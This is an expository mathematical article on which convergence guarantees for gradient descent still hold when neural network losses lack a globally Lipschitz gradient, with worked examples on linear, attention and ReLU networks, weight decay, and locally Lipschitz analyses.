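# Gradient descent on neural network losses without a globally Lipschitz gradient: which convergence guarantees survive

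## Gradient descent and the usual rule for its step size

Gradient descent is an iterative method for minimising a differentiable function, and some variant of it trains almost every neural network. A network computes its output from an input and a long list of adjustable numbers, the weights. Training compares the outputs with the right answers on a set of examples and condenses the errors into a single number, the loss. Once the examples are fixed, the loss depends on the weights alone. Write it f(w), with w the vector of all the weights. The gradient ∇f(w) is the vector of first derivatives, and it gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so gradient descent moves the other way:

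wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η ∇f(wₜ)

Here η > 0 is the step size, or learning rate. Full-batch gradient descent computes ∇f from all the training examples at every step. Stochastic gradient descent estimates ∇f from a small random sample, which takes less computation per step but adds noise.

How large η can be depends on the second derivatives of the loss, which form a matrix called the Hessian. The Hessian describes how the gradient changes as the weights move. Its largest eigenvalue at a given w is called the sharpness, and it measures the curvature in the direction where the loss bends upwards most. Where the sharpness is high, the gradient can change a lot over a short distance, so a long step can overshoot and raise the loss. Very short steps are safe but slow. The standard approach is to assume that the curvature has an upper bound and choose η based on that bound. Neural network losses in general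 have no such bound, so guarantees that rely on it need to be re-examined.

### The descent lemma

The gradient is globally Lipschitz with constant β if

‖∇f(v) − ∇f(w)‖ ≤ β ‖v − w‖ for every pair of weight vectors v and w.

For a twice differentiable loss, this means that every eigenvalue of the Hessian lies between −β and β at every w, so the sharpness never exceeds β. Many texts write L instead of β and call such a function L-smooth. Patel and Berahas (2022) note in *Gradient Descent in the Absence of Global Lipschitz Continuity of the Gradients* that linear networks with three or more layers are among the models that violate the condition.

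The step-size rule follows in a few lines, given here as in Weissmann (2026), in *Introduction to stochastic gradient methods*. Move from w to w + d and integrate the slope along the way:

f(w + d) = f(w) + ∇f(w)ᵀd + ∫₀¹ [∇f(w + sd) − ∇f(w)]ᵀ d ds

By the Lipschitz condition the square bracket has length at most βs‖d‖, so the integral is at most (β/2)‖d‖². Hence

f(w + d) ≤ f(w) + ∇f(w)ᵀd + (β/2)‖d‖²

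This is the descent lemma. Now let d be the gradient step −η∇f(wₜ):

f(wₜ₊₁) ≤ f(wₜ) − η(1 − βη/2) ‖∇f(wₜ)‖²

The factor η(1 − βη/2) is positive exactly when 0 < η < 2/β. For such a step size, the loss falls at every step unless the gradient is zero. The guaranteed drop is largest at η = 1/β, where it equals ‖∇f(wₜ)‖²/(2β). The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) recommends this value as the natural choice.

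The proof needs less than a globally Lipschitz gradient. It needs only an upper bound on the curvature, so strong downward curvature does no harm here. More importantly for neural networks, this bound has to hold only on the segment between the old weights and the new ones, because the integral runs only over that segment. But the segment's endpoint depends on η, which the bound is supposed to determine.

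### Why 2/λ is the exact limit on a quadratic

A loss with a single weight is enough to show that no larger threshold could be safe for every function. Take f(x) = ½λx² with λ > 0. Its gradient is λx and its sharpness is λ everywhere, so β = λ. The update becomes

xₜ₊₁ = (1 − ηλ) xₜ

and each step multiplies the weight by the same factor. The weight shrinks towards the minimum at zero when |1 − ηλ| < 1, that is, when 0 < η < 2/λ. With λ = 4 the limit is 0.5. Here are two runs from x = 1, one on each side of it:

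| Step | x, with η = 0.4 | Loss | x, with η = 0.6 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | −0.6 | 0.72 | −1.4 | 3.92 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.26 | 1.96 | 7.68 |
| 3 | −0.22 | 0.093 | −2.74 | 15.1 |
| 4 | 0.13 | 0.034 | 3.84 | 29.5 |
| 10 | 0.006 | 0.00007 | 28.9 | 1,673 |

Both runs overshoot the minimum at every step and land on the other side. The run with η = 0.4 lands closer to the minimum each time, while the run with η = 0.6 lands farther away. At exactly η = 0.5, the weight keeps jumping between 1 and −1 and the loss stays at 2. *Convergence Rates for Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (MacDonald, Min and colleagues, 2025) uses the same quadratic to explain the classical limit, then turns to the fact that practitioners often train networks beyond it.

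A quadratic in many weights splits into independent one-variable quadratics, one for each eigenvector of the Hessian. The largest eigenvalue limits the step size, which slows progress along the flattest direction. If the largest eigenvalue is 100 times the smallest, each step with the best constant step size still leaves 99/101 of the distance to the minimum in the worst case, so reducing that distance by a factor of ten takes about 115 steps.

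### How fast the gradient becomes small

On a general loss there is no such formula for the weights, but the guaranteed drops add up. Let f⋆ be the greatest lower bound of the loss. Summing the descent inequality over the first T steps cancels all the intermediate losses:

η(1 − βη/2) · Σ ‖∇f(wₜ)‖² ≤ f(w₀) − f(w_T) ≤ f(w₀) − f⋆, with the sum over t = 0, …, T − 1

The smallest of T numbers is at most their average. With η = 1/β this gives

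min ‖∇f(wₜ)‖² ≤ 2β (f(w₀) − f⋆) / T

Each step with a large gradient lowers the loss, and the total decrease cannot exceed f(w₀) − f⋆, so the gradient cannot stay large indefinitely. Gradient descent is guaranteed to reach a gradient norm of at most ε at some point within 2β(f(w₀) − f⋆)/ε² steps. An advantage of this bound is that the number of weights does not appear in it, but the guaranteed rate is slow. With β = 10, a starting gap of 2 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 400,000 steps.

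Sharper analysis can improve the constant in this bound but not the power of ε. Rotaru, Glineur and Patrinos (2024) worked out the exact worst case for every constant step size below 2/β in *Exact worst-case convergence rates of gradient descent*. At η = 1/β, their result improves on the bound above by a factor of about 1.5, and the best constant step size is slightly longer, about 1.15/β. Carmon, Duchi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Lower Bounds for Finding Stationary Points I* that no algorithm can improve on 1/ε² over all functions with a globally Lipschitz gradient, even if it makes random choices and has access to every higher derivative, so a faster guarantee needs a further assumption about the loss.

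### Four results that go by the name of convergence

Papers on gradient descent use the word "convergence" for several different things:

- the loss falls at every step;
- some gradient along the run becomes small;
- the weights converge to one point;
- that point is a global minimum.

The standard theorem assumes a globally Lipschitz gradient, a loss bounded below and a constant step size η below 2/β. Under these assumptions, the loss falls and the gradient norm tends to zero, because the sum of all the squared gradient norms is finite. The 1/T rate holds for the best iterate so far, but not for the latest one. Weissmann also shows that any point the weights keep returning arbitrarily close to must be stationary, meaning that the gradient there is zero, but such a point may not exist.

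In logistic regression on a single example, gradient descent can drive the gradient to zero while the weight grows without limit. The loss can take the form f(w) = log(1 + e⁻ʷ), whose gradient has Lipschitz constant β = 1/4. The slope is negative everywhere, so gradient descent keeps increasing w, and the loss and gradient both approach zero.

Keeping the weights bounded does not guarantee that they converge to a single point either. The clearest counterexample concerns gradient flow, dw/dt = −∇f(w), which is the limit of gradient descent as the step size goes to zero. Gruen (2024), in *Non-sufficiency of smoothness in the gradient conjecture*, recalls the "Mexican hat" functions, on which a gradient flow path spirals toward a whole circle instead of a single point. Convergence to a point can fail even when the function is convex. *Curiosities and counterexamples in smooth convex optimization*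 (2020) constructs a smooth convex function of two variables on which the loss values of gradient descent converge but its iterates do not. That example chooses each step size η by exact line search, which minimizes the loss along the gradient direction, so it does not carry over directly to a constant step size.

If the weights converge, their limit is a stationary point, but it may still have a high loss. For example, the function f(x, y) = ½x² + cos y has β = 1 and a minimum value of −1. From any start with y = 0, gradient descent keeps y at zero and converges to the saddle point at the origin, where the loss is 1. *Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers* (2016) considers functions on which every stationary point is either a local minimum or a saddle with some strictly downward curvature. With a random start and a constant η below 1/β, the probability of converging to one of those saddles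 is zero. The theorem does not bound how long the weights may stay near a saddle before moving away.

It also leaves open whether the local minimum is a global one, and a better step-size rule would not help. Among functions of d weights with a Lipschitz gradient, the computation needed in the worst case to get within ε of the lowest loss grows at least like (1/ε)ᵈ, a classical result of Nemirovski and Yudin that Carmon and colleagues cite. Any proof that gradient descent finds a global minimum of a large network's loss must therefore rely on special structure in that loss.

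### The Polyak-Łojasiewicz inequality

The structure that such proofs use most often is the Polyak-Łojasiewicz (PL) inequality. It requires a constant μ > 0 such that, for every w,

‖∇f(w)‖² ≥ 2μ (f(w) − f⋆)

Under this condition, the gradient can be small only where the loss is close to its lowest value. Boris Polyak and Stanisław Łojasiewicz each published the condition in 1963. It became common in machine learning after *Linear Convergence of Gradient and Proximal-Gradient Methods Under the Polyak-Łojasiewicz Condition* (Karimi, Nutini and Schmidt, 2016) showed that it was weaker than the main alternatives then in use and shortened the proof.

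The proof is one substitution. For η ≤ 1/β the descent inequality guarantees a drop of at least (η/2)‖∇f(wₜ)‖², and the PL inequality turns this into

f(wₜ₊₁) − f⋆ ≤ (1 − ημ)(f(wₜ) − f⋆)

so after T steps the gap is at most (1 − ημ)ᵀ times what it was at the start. The rate is now geometric (optimisation texts call it linear), with factor 1 − μ/β at η = 1/β.

The PL inequality also gives the two missing guarantees, that every stationary point is a global minimum and that the weights converge. At a stationary point the left side of the inequality is zero, so f(w) = f⋆. The descent lemma also implies ‖∇f(w)‖² ≤ 2β(f(w) − f⋆), so the length of each step, η‖∇f(wₜ)‖, shrinks at least geometrically. The whole path therefore has finite length, and the weights converge to one point. If there are many global minima, the starting point determines which one the run reaches.

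None of this requires convexity. Karimi and colleagues give the example f(x) = x² + 3 sin²x, whose curvature ranges from −4 to 8 and which satisfies the inequality with μ = 1/32. At η = 1/8 the guaranteed factor is 1 − 1/256. Starting from x = 3, where the loss is about 9, the theorem guarantees a loss near 0.001 after roughly 2,300 steps, but an actual run reaches it in eight. Guarantees of this kind cover the worst function that fits the constants, and gradient descent can converge much faster on a particular function.

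Karimi and colleagues prove that if the sampled gradients have a bounded mean square, stochastic gradient descent with a small constant step size η gives the same kind of geometric decrease in the expected loss, but only down to a level proportional to η.

Linear least squares always satisfies the PL inequality, even when it has infinitely many solutions. For most other losses, the condition is hard to check. Karimi, Nutini and Schmidt (2026) write in *The Polyak-Łojasiewicz Paper*, a retrospective on their own work, that they know of no simple test for it, and that the sum of two functions that satisfy it may not satisfy it. In machine learning the loss is a sum over examples, so showing that each example's loss satisfies the condition is not enough to show that the total loss does.

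The PL inequality is also a severe condition to impose on a loss over all possible weights. Boumal, Criscitiello and Rebjock (2026), in *Smooth, globally Polyak–Łojasiewicz functions are nonlinear least-squares*, proved that if an infinitely differentiable function satisfies the inequality everywhere, its minimisers form one connected set without holes. If that set is bounded, it is a single point. Even a network of two linear layers with one weight each, x and y, violates the condition when trained to map the input 1 to the output 1. The loss is ½(xy − 1)². Its minimisers lie on the two separate branches of the hyperbola xy = 1, and at the origin, between the branches, the gradient is zero while the loss is ½. Proofs for networks therefore use the PL inequality only in a limited region, and must also show that the weights stay inside it.

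## Why the curvature of a neural network loss has no upper limit

The two-weight linear network that violates the PL inequality also has a loss with unbounded curvature. With its weights renamed u and v, the loss is

f(u, v) = ½(uv − 1)²

The gradient is (uv − 1)·(v, u). A second round of differentiation gives the Hessian, with rows

(v², 2uv − 1) and (2uv − 1, u²)

At any minimum, uv = 1, so both off-diagonal entries equal 1 and the determinant, u²v² − 1, is zero. One eigenvalue is therefore 0, and the other equals the trace, so the sharpness is u² + v².

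The curvature has no upper limit. It is 2 at the minimum (1, 1), about 100 at (10, 0.1) and about 10,000 at (100, 0.01), although the network computes the same function at all three points. Multiplying one weight by a large constant and dividing the other by it leaves their product unchanged, but makes the output very sensitive to the smaller weight. At (100, 0.01), increasing v from 0.01 to 0.02 doubles the output.

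So no constant β works for this loss over the whole plane. Considering only weights with a low loss does not help, because every sublevel set (all the weights whose loss is at most a given value) contains the entire hyperbola of minima, along which the curvature is unbounded. The curvature of x⁴ is also unbounded over the whole line, but each of its sublevel sets is a bounded interval, on which the curvature has a maximum.

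### No fixed step size is safe for every start

If the two weights start out equal, gradient descent keeps them equal. Write u = v = a. The update is

a → a(1 − η(a² − 1))

Here are three runs with η = 0.1:

| Step | Start at 2 | Start at 4 | Start at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| 1 | 1.4 | −2 | −7 |
| 2 | 1.27 | −1.4 | 26.6 |
| 3 | 1.19 | −1.27 | −1,853 |
| 4 | 1.14 | −1.19 | 636 million |

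The first run converges to the minimum at a = 1, the second converges to the minimum at a = −1, and the third diverges. For a above 1, a step brings the weight closer to zero exactly when η(a² − 1) < 2, or equivalently a² < 1 + 2/η. With η = 0.1, the boundary is √21, about 4.58. A run that starts at exactly √21 alternates between √21 and −√21 forever, and a run that starts at any larger value moves farther from zero at every step.

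A smaller step size moves the boundary outwards but does not remove it. With η = 0.001, the boundary is at about 44.7. For every fixed η, gradient descent diverges from some starting points, so without the constant β, both the proof of the standard theorem and its conclusion fail for this loss.

Equal weights are a special case, but the full answer is known. Liang and Montúfar (2025), in *Gradient Descent with Large Step Sizes*, found the exact limit for almost every start. Writing S = u² + v² for the squared norm of the starting weights, gradient descent on this loss converges to a global minimum if η is below both 1 and

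8 / (S + √(S² − 16(uv − 1)))

and it fails to reach any minimum if η is above either of them. *State-Dependent Lyapunov Analysis of Rank-1 Matrix Factorization* (2026) restates the result and specifies that, for η below 1, the failing runs diverge. On the line u = v the formula reproduces the boundary a² = 1 + 2/η. For large weights it is close to 4/S, so doubling the starting weights cuts the largest usable step size to about a quarter. A start at (6, 0) allows step sizes up to 0.111, and a start at (7, 0) only up to 0.081.

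The words "almost every" exclude starting points such as u = v = √11. With η = 0.1, gradient descent moves from there exactly onto the saddle at the origin in one step and stays there.

### Sharpness at the starting point does not decide the matter

The classical rule limits the sharpness to 2/η, which is 20 when η = 0.1. At u = v = 4 the eigenvalues of the Hessian are 47 and −15, so the sharpness is more than twice the limit. Yet the first step from there cuts the loss from 112.5 to 4.5.

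The explanation lies in the segment that the step covers. On the line u = v, the curvature along the line is 3a² − 1. The step goes from 4 to −2 and crosses the region around the origin, where the curvature is low and partly negative. For any twice differentiable loss, the change over a step d is exactly

f(w + d) − f(w) = ∇f(w)ᵀd + ½κ‖d‖²

where κ is the average curvature along the segment in the direction of the step, with more weight on the part near the start. For a gradient step this means that the loss falls exactly when κ < 2/η. From 4 to −2, κ is 17, which is below 20.

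A step can also increase the loss when the sharpness at the current weights is below 2/η. Suppose η = 1.8, so 2/η is 1.11, and u = v = 0.7. The sharpness there is only 0.51, but one step moves both weights to 1.34, where the sharpness is 4.4, and the loss rises from 0.13 to 0.32. A safe step-size rule therefore needs information about the curvature ahead, which the sharpness at the current weights does not provide.

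### How depth affects the growth

A chain of L linear layers with one weight each has the loss ½(w₁w₂⋯w_L − 1)². Its second derivative with respect to one weight is the square of the product of the other L − 1 weights, so if all the weights grow in proportion, the curvature grows like the weight norm to the power 2L − 2. The mixed second derivatives contain no higher power. The exponent is the same for linear layers with full weight matrices and squared loss, because the squared output has degree 2L in the weights and differentiating twice lowers the degree by two.

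Depth greatly increases the sharpness even when the weights are modest. If every weight equals a, with a at least 1, the sharpness is (2L − 1)a²ᴸ⁻² − (L − 1)aᴸ⁻². The table lists this sharpness at a = 2 and the boundary beyond which gradient descent diverges when started from equal weights.

| Layers | Sharpness when every weight is 2 | Boundary for equal starting weights, η = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
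| 2 | 11 | 4.58 |
| 4 | 436 | 1.68 |
| 8 | 245,312 | 1.25 |

As with two layers, high curvature also occurs at zero loss. At a minimum of the chain, the sharpness is the sum of 1/wᵢ² over all the weights. Four weights of 1/8, 2, 2 and 2 multiply to 1 and have a sharpness of about 65. With eight layers, one weight of 1/128 and seven of 2 also multiply to 1, but their sharpness is about 16,400.

*Gradient Descent for Deep Matrix Factorization* (2020) studies chains of matrices in which every matrix starts out the same. It derives a limit on the step size that is sufficient for convergence and, up to a constant factor, necessary.

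The curvature still cannot grow arbitrarily fast when there are smooth nonlinear activation functions between the layers. In *Convergence Guarantees of Gradient Descent for Neural Networks via Generalized Lipschitz Smoothness*, Mu and Klabjan (2026) proved that for fully connected networks with activations such as tanh, sigmoid and softplus, the gradient's rate of change is at most a polynomial of degree 2L − 2 in the weight norms, times a factor that grows with the square root of the loss.

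### Cross-entropy does not restore the bound

The curvature can be unbounded even with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, which penalises large errors less heavily than squared loss does. When the label is 1, cross-entropy is the function log(1 + e⁻ᶻ) from the logistic regression example, where z is now the network's raw output before its conversion into a probability. As a function of z, its slope is never steeper than 1, and its second derivative never exceeds 1/4.

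With cross-entropy, two weights are still enough to make the curvature unbounded. If z = uv, the second derivative of the loss with respect to u at u = 0 is v²/4, which grows with the size of v. Cross-entropy does change where the curvature is high. The loss is almost linear in z when z is far from zero, so the curvature is high only where the weights are large and the output is moderate.

The best-known proofs use deeper examples. In *Global Convergence and Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Patel, Zhang and Tian (2022) proved that three standard models lack a globally Lipschitz gradient. One is a chain of four linear layers with a sigmoid output. Its data consist of two equally likely examples, the input 0 with label 0 and the input 1 with label 1. When one weight is zero and the other three equal w, the Hessian norm is at least w⁶/8, which is 125,000 at w = 10. The exponent matches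 2L − 2 for L = 4 layers.

The curvature can grow without limit even in a recurrent network with only two trainable weights, s on the input and r on the internal state. The network reads a sequence of four numbers and multiplies its internal state by r at each step after the first, so its final output is r³s. At s = 0, the curvature in the direction of s is at least r⁶/8, which grows without limit as r increases. Using r three times has the same effect as stacking layers.

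The remaining model is Poisson regression, which predicts counts and is not a neural network. Its expected loss in the paper's example is −θ + exp(eᶿ − 1), a convex function of one parameter θ. The curvature is 2 at θ = 0, about 37,000 at θ = 2 and about 82 billion at θ = 3. An exponential in the model is enough to make the curvature unbounded, even when the model has no depth and the loss is convex. The curvature also grows far faster here than in any of the networks above.

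A weaker condition that lets the curvature grow with the gradient might cover these losses. *Recent Advances in Non-convex Smoothness Conditions* (Patel and Varner, 2024) orders several smoothness conditions by generality. A globally Lipschitz gradient is the most restrictive. The next condition bounds the Hessian norm by C₀ + C₁‖∇f(w)‖^ρ for some constants, and (L0, L1)-smoothness is the case ρ = 1. An equivalent variant averages the gradient norm along the segment between two points. A locally Lipschitz gradient, which needs a Lipschitz constant only on each bounded region, is the most general.

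Patel and Varner then tested these conditions on a deep linear classifier. For four layers the loss is log(1 + exp(−w₁w₂w₃w₄)), and they evaluated it at the weights (1/n, 1, 1, n log n) as n increases. At n = 1,000 the gradient norm is about 7, while the Hessian norm is at least in the tens of thousands. The gradient norm grows like log n and the Hessian norm grows at least as fast as n, so the curvature outgrows every power ρ of the gradient norm. They extended the argument to every linear classifier with four or more layers, of any width. Of the conditions they compared, only the locally Lipschitz gradient holds for these classifiers.

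These points are extreme, with one weight nearly 7,000 times as large as its neighbour. The counterexamples rule out a bound that holds everywhere, but they do not show that training from an ordinary starting point ever reaches such weights.

### Attention

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, contain attention layers. For each token of a text, such a layer computes a weighted average over the tokens. The layer scores token j for token i's average by multiplying a query computed from i by a key computed from j. The softmax function then turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. The layer computes queries and keys with separate weight matrices, and its output depends on these two matrices only through their product.

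That product recreates the problem of the two-weight network. In the formulas of *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (2025), the derivative of attention with respect to the query weights contains the key weights as a factor. In a minimal head with two tokens, whose values are 1 and 0, a single query weight q and a single key weight k, the output for the token with value 1 is 1/(1 + e^(−qk)). If the target is ¾ and the loss is squared, the minima lie on the hyperbola qk = ln 3, and the sharpness there is (3/16)²(q² + k²), or about 0.035(q² + k²). Softmax keeps the output between 0 and 1 and makes the coefficient small, but the sharpness still grows without limit along the hyperbola.

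Small changes in the input to attention can also cause large changes in its output. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) shows that with fixed weights, the output of standard dot-product attention has no Lipschitz constant as a function of the input. Many transformers therefore control its inputs by applying layer normalisation first, which rescales each token's vector to a standard size.

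Wang (2026) proved in *Convergence of Gradient Descent for General Neural Network Architectures* that the curvature of a transformer with normalisation before each block is bounded by a polynomial in the weight norms. Softmax, layer normalisation and the common smooth activations each satisfy a bound of this kind, and so do sums, products and compositions of such functions. The layer normalisation in the proof includes a small positive constant under the square root. Without it, the curvature could also grow without limit as the vector being rescaled shrinks towards zero.

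### Logistic regression and weight decay

Logistic regression with cross-entropy loss has a globally Lipschitz gradient. Its output is linear in the weights, z = xᵀw, so each example contributes at most ¼‖x‖² to the curvature, whatever the weights are, and β is at most a quarter of the mean squared length of the inputs. For the same reason, a network has a global β under squared loss or cross-entropy if training changes only the last layer and no activation function follows it, because the earlier layers then act as fixed inputs. This bound can fail when two trainable weights multiply each other, because the output is then no longer linear in the trainable weights.

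The standard theorem therefore applies, but the weights can still grow without limit, as they do with a single data point. This happens whenever some weight vector classifies every example correctly, because the loss then has no finite minimizer.

Weight decay does not make an unbounded curvature bounded. It discourages large weights by adding (λ/2)‖w‖² to the loss, with λ > 0, and this raises every eigenvalue of the Hessian by λ. The feedforward and recurrent examples of Patel and colleagues already include such a penalty. For the two-weight network with equal weights, weight decay moves the divergence boundary from a² = 1 + 2/η to a² = 1 + 2/η − λ. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.1, the boundary value of a falls from 4.58 to 4.57.

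Weight decay changes the set of minima and the sublevel sets. In the two-weight network with λ = 0.1, the hyperbola of minima shrinks to two points, near (0.95, 0.95) and (−0.95, −0.95), each with a sharpness of 1.8. If the original loss is never negative, a total loss of at most c implies ‖w‖² ≤ 2c/λ, so every sublevel set is bounded. If the loss is also twice continuously differentiable, the curvature on each sublevel set has a maximum.

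That maximum depends on where training starts, and a step size based on it can be far smaller than necessary. At (5, 5), again with λ = 0.1, the loss is 290.5. The sublevel set at that height includes (76, 0), where the sharpness is almost 5,800, so a rule based on the highest curvature in the set would require η below 0.00035. Runs from (5, 5) converge with step sizes up to about 0.083, which is about 240 times as large.

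Regularisation does not make it easier to tell which starting points converge, either. Without weight decay, the boundary between convergence and divergence is a smooth curve, apart from a set of starting points with probability zero. Liang and Montúfar proved that with a small positive weight decay λ, the boundary is self-similar and contains smaller copies of itself at ever finer scales. Near the boundary, a tiny change in the starting point can make a converging run diverge.

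### ReLU networks have jumps in the gradient

The slope of the activation function ReLU, which returns max(0, z), jumps from 0 to 1 at z = 0, so the gradient of the loss can jump as well. The gradient can therefore fail to be Lipschitz even in a small neighbourhood of weights of moderate size, unlike in the examples so far, where the curvature is finite at every point and grows only as the weights do.

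Katende (2025), in *Why Smooth Stability Assumptions Fail for ReLU Learning*, gives a proof with one neuron, max(0, wx + b), and squared loss on a single example with target y. When wx + b is negative, the output is constant and the gradient is zero. When wx + b is just above zero, the gradient has length close to |y|·‖(x, 1)‖. Two weight vectors on opposite sides of the boundary wx + b = 0 can be arbitrarily close while their gradients still differ by about this much, so the ratio in the Lipschitz condition has no upper limit when x and y are both nonzero.

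A jump in the slope hinders convergence most when it lies at a minimum. This happens with one ReLU neuron that has a single weight w and two training examples, with inputs 1 and −1 and target −1 for both. The sum of the squared losses is ½(|w| + 1)² + ½, with its minimum at w = 0, where the slope jumps from −1 to 1. Gradient descent with η = 0.1 eventually alternates between about 0.053 and −0.053. A smaller constant step size makes the oscillation smaller, but the slope stays at least 1 in absolute value unless the weight lands exactly on zero. Otherwise, the weight converges to zero only if the step size shrinks over time. The standard guarantee that the gradient becomes small therefore fails here, even though the loss is convex and its curvature is at most 1 everywhere except at w = 0.

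Minima of this kind may be common. Kumar (2024), in *GD doesn't make the cut*, cites a finding by Laurent and von Brecht that local minima of ReLU networks typically lie at points without a gradient. Kumar also trained convolutional image classifiers with 11 and 19 layers, once with ReLU and once with GELU, a smooth function of similar shape. The GELU versions trained faster, by a wider margin at 19 layers than at 11. But the difference vanished when the networks included batch normalisation, which standardises the values inside the network across a batch of examples. Batch normalisation doesn't remove the kinks, so the experiment is weak evidence that they slowed training.

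Replacing ReLU with a smooth approximation makes the gradient continuous, but Katende proved that the Lipschitz constant of the one-neuron loss's gradient, if it exists, must tend to infinity as the approximation approaches ReLU. For example, the largest second derivative of the softplus function log(1 + eᵏᶻ)/k is k/4, and a close fit to ReLU requires a large k.

The loss of a deep ReLU network can have both jumps in its gradient and unbounded curvature between them. While no neuron switches on or off, the network behaves like a chain of linear layers made up of the active neurons, so its curvature under squared loss can grow like the weight norm to the power 2L − 2, where L is the number of layers. Replacing ReLU with GELU or softplus removes the jumps but not this growth.

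## What can be proved when the gradient is only locally Lipschitz

With smooth activation functions such as tanh or softplus, a network's loss has a continuous Hessian, so its curvature has a maximum on every bounded region and its gradient is locally Lipschitz. A proof can use the maximum over one of these regions in place of a global β if it also shows that the weights stay inside that region.

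### A small constant step size on a bounded sublevel set

The simplest guarantee applies when the sublevel set S = {w : f(w) ≤ f(w₀)} is bounded. Gradient descent then stays inside S if its constant step size η is small enough. The proof needs a curvature bound along the segment between consecutive iterates. Because that segment depends on η, the proof first assumes η ≤ c for some provisional limit c.

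1. Let R be the radius of a ball around the origin that contains S, and let G be the largest gradient norm on S. With η ≤ c, every step from a point of S ends within a distance R + cG of the origin.
2. Let β be the Lipschitz constant of the gradient on the ball of radius R + cG. This ball contains the whole segment of every such step, so the descent lemma holds along the segment with this β.
3. Choose η below 2/β and no larger than c. A step from S then does not raise the loss, so it ends in S, and the same argument covers the next step.

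The loss falls at every step unless the gradient is zero. Adding up the guaranteed drops, as in the standard proof, shows that the gradient tends to zero, with the same 1/T rate for the best iterate. Since S is bounded, the weights also come arbitrarily close to at least one point infinitely often, and every such point is stationary. Patel and Berahas trace a version of this result to an exercise in Dimitri Bertsekas's textbook *Nonlinear Programming*.

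For a twice differentiable loss, the ceiling is unnecessary, and β can be the largest sharpness on S itself. A step from w in S with η < 2/β then stays in S. Suppose instead that it left S partway along its segment. The curvature is at most β up to the exit point, so the loss there is strictly below f(w) by the descent lemma. But the loss at an exit point equals f(w₀), which is at least f(w), a contradiction.

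This argument requires a bound on the curvature over S, but S itself can be unbounded. For example, if f(x) = eˣ, then S is the half-line (−∞, x₀], where the curvature is at most f(x₀). Any step size η below 2/f(x₀) therefore lowers the loss at every step and sends the gradient to zero, while x decreases without bound.

With weight decay and a non-negative loss, S lies in the ball of radius √(2f₀/λ), where f₀ is the starting value of the total loss. For the earlier two-weight network started at (5, 5) with λ = 0.1, the radius is about 76 and the largest sharpness on the ball is about 8,700, so every η below 0.00023 is safe.

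The permitted step size now depends on the starting point. From (10, 10), the same rule requires η below 0.000014, about a seventeenth of the previous limit. Depth makes this dependence much stronger. In a chain of four layers with one weight each, doubling large starting weights multiplies f₀ by about 2⁸, the radius by 2⁴ and the curvature on the ball by 2²⁴, so the permitted step size shrinks by a factor of about 17 million.

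The bound on the number of steps is also very loose. From (5, 5) with η = 1/β, the theorem guarantees a gradient norm of 0.01 within about 50 billion steps, but an actual run with that step size takes about 23,000.

### Step sizes that shrink on a fixed schedule

β is rarely known in practice. One option is to choose step sizes ηₜ in advance that tend to zero but have an infinite sum, such as ηₜ = 1/(t + 1). The step sizes eventually fall below 2/β, whatever β is, and the infinite sum prevents the run from stalling too early. If the step sizes are 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, their sum is finite, and gradient descent on ½x² from x = 1 stalls near 0.58 instead of reaching zero.

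When the gradient is globally Lipschitz and the loss is bounded below, every such schedule makes the loss converge and the gradient tend to zero, even if the weights grow without limit, as they can in logistic regression.

Patel and Berahas worked out how much of this still holds when the gradient is only locally Lipschitz. Their only other assumption about the loss is that it is bounded below. They also allow different step sizes for different weights, as long as the largest is never more than a fixed multiple of the smallest. AdaGrad and similar methods, which compute step sizes from past gradients, might fit this framework, but it is hard to verify that their step sizes sum to infinity.

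The proof follows the gap f(wₜ) − f⋆ while the run stays in a ball of radius R, and counts the gap as zero once the run has left. It therefore needs an upper bound that also covers the step on which the run leaves. For w in the ball and any v, the bound should have the form

[f(v) − f⋆ if v is in the ball, otherwise 0] ≤ f(w) − f⋆ + ∇f(w)ᵀ(v − w) + C‖v − w‖²

The naive choice is C = β_R/2, where β_R is the Lipschitz constant of the gradient on the ball. When v is in the ball, this is the ordinary descent lemma. When v is outside, the left side is zero but the right side can be negative. Patel and Berahas give this example:

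f(x) = 10(1 − x) for x ≤ 1, and f(x) = 1/(10x − 9) − 1 for x > 1

Here f⋆ = −1. For R = 1, the function is a straight line between −1 and 1, so β_R = 0. A gradient step with η = 1 from x = 1 ends at x = 11, and the naive bound becomes 0 ≤ 0 + 1 − 100 = −99, which is false. The bound fails because it extends the steep slope at x = 1 far into a region where the function is almost flat.

Their repair adds a margin δ > 0 around the ball and uses

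C_R = β′/2 + G_R/δ

where β′ is the Lipschitz constant of the gradient on the ball of radius R + δ, and G_R is the largest gradient norm on the ball of radius R. If v lies within the larger ball, the descent lemma with β′ proves the bound. If v lies farther out, the step is longer than δ. The slope term is then at most G_R‖v − w‖ in size, which is less than (G_R/δ)‖v − w‖², so the right side cannot be negative. In the example, δ = 1 gives C_R = 110 and a right side of 10,901.

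For a gradient step, the right side equals

f(wₜ) − f⋆ − ηₜ(1 − C_R ηₜ)‖∇f(wₜ)‖²

Because ηₜ tends to zero, it eventually stays below 1/(2C_R). From then on, each step inside the ball lowers the loss by at least (ηₜ/2)‖∇f(wₜ)‖². The total drop is finite and the sum of the step sizes is infinite, so a run that stays in the ball must reach points where the gradient is arbitrarily close to zero.

It remains to show that the gradient does not repeatedly grow back after becoming small. For its norm to rise from ε/2 to ε, the weights must move at least ε/(2β_R). Late in the run, moving that far with gradients of that size lowers the loss by at least ε²/(16β_R). The total decrease in the loss is finite, so only finitely many such rises can occur, and the gradient tends to zero.

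The theorem therefore implies that either the weights are unbounded, or the loss converges to a finite value and the gradient tends to zero. Unbounded weights leave every ball at some time, but they may return.

Patel and Berahas also describe the limit points of a bounded run, which are the points to which the weights keep returning arbitrarily closely. All of them are stationary, and they form a connected set because the steps become too short to keep jumping across a gap. The set is therefore either a single point or infinite, and deciding which requires further assumptions. A bounded run thus cannot end up alternating between two points, as the run with constant step size did from √21. The set also contains no open region, because a run that entered one would reach a zero gradient and stop there.

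The theorem gives no rate of convergence. The constant C_R depends on the size of the ball, and the assumptions do not bound that size in advance.

### Losses that defeat a schedule

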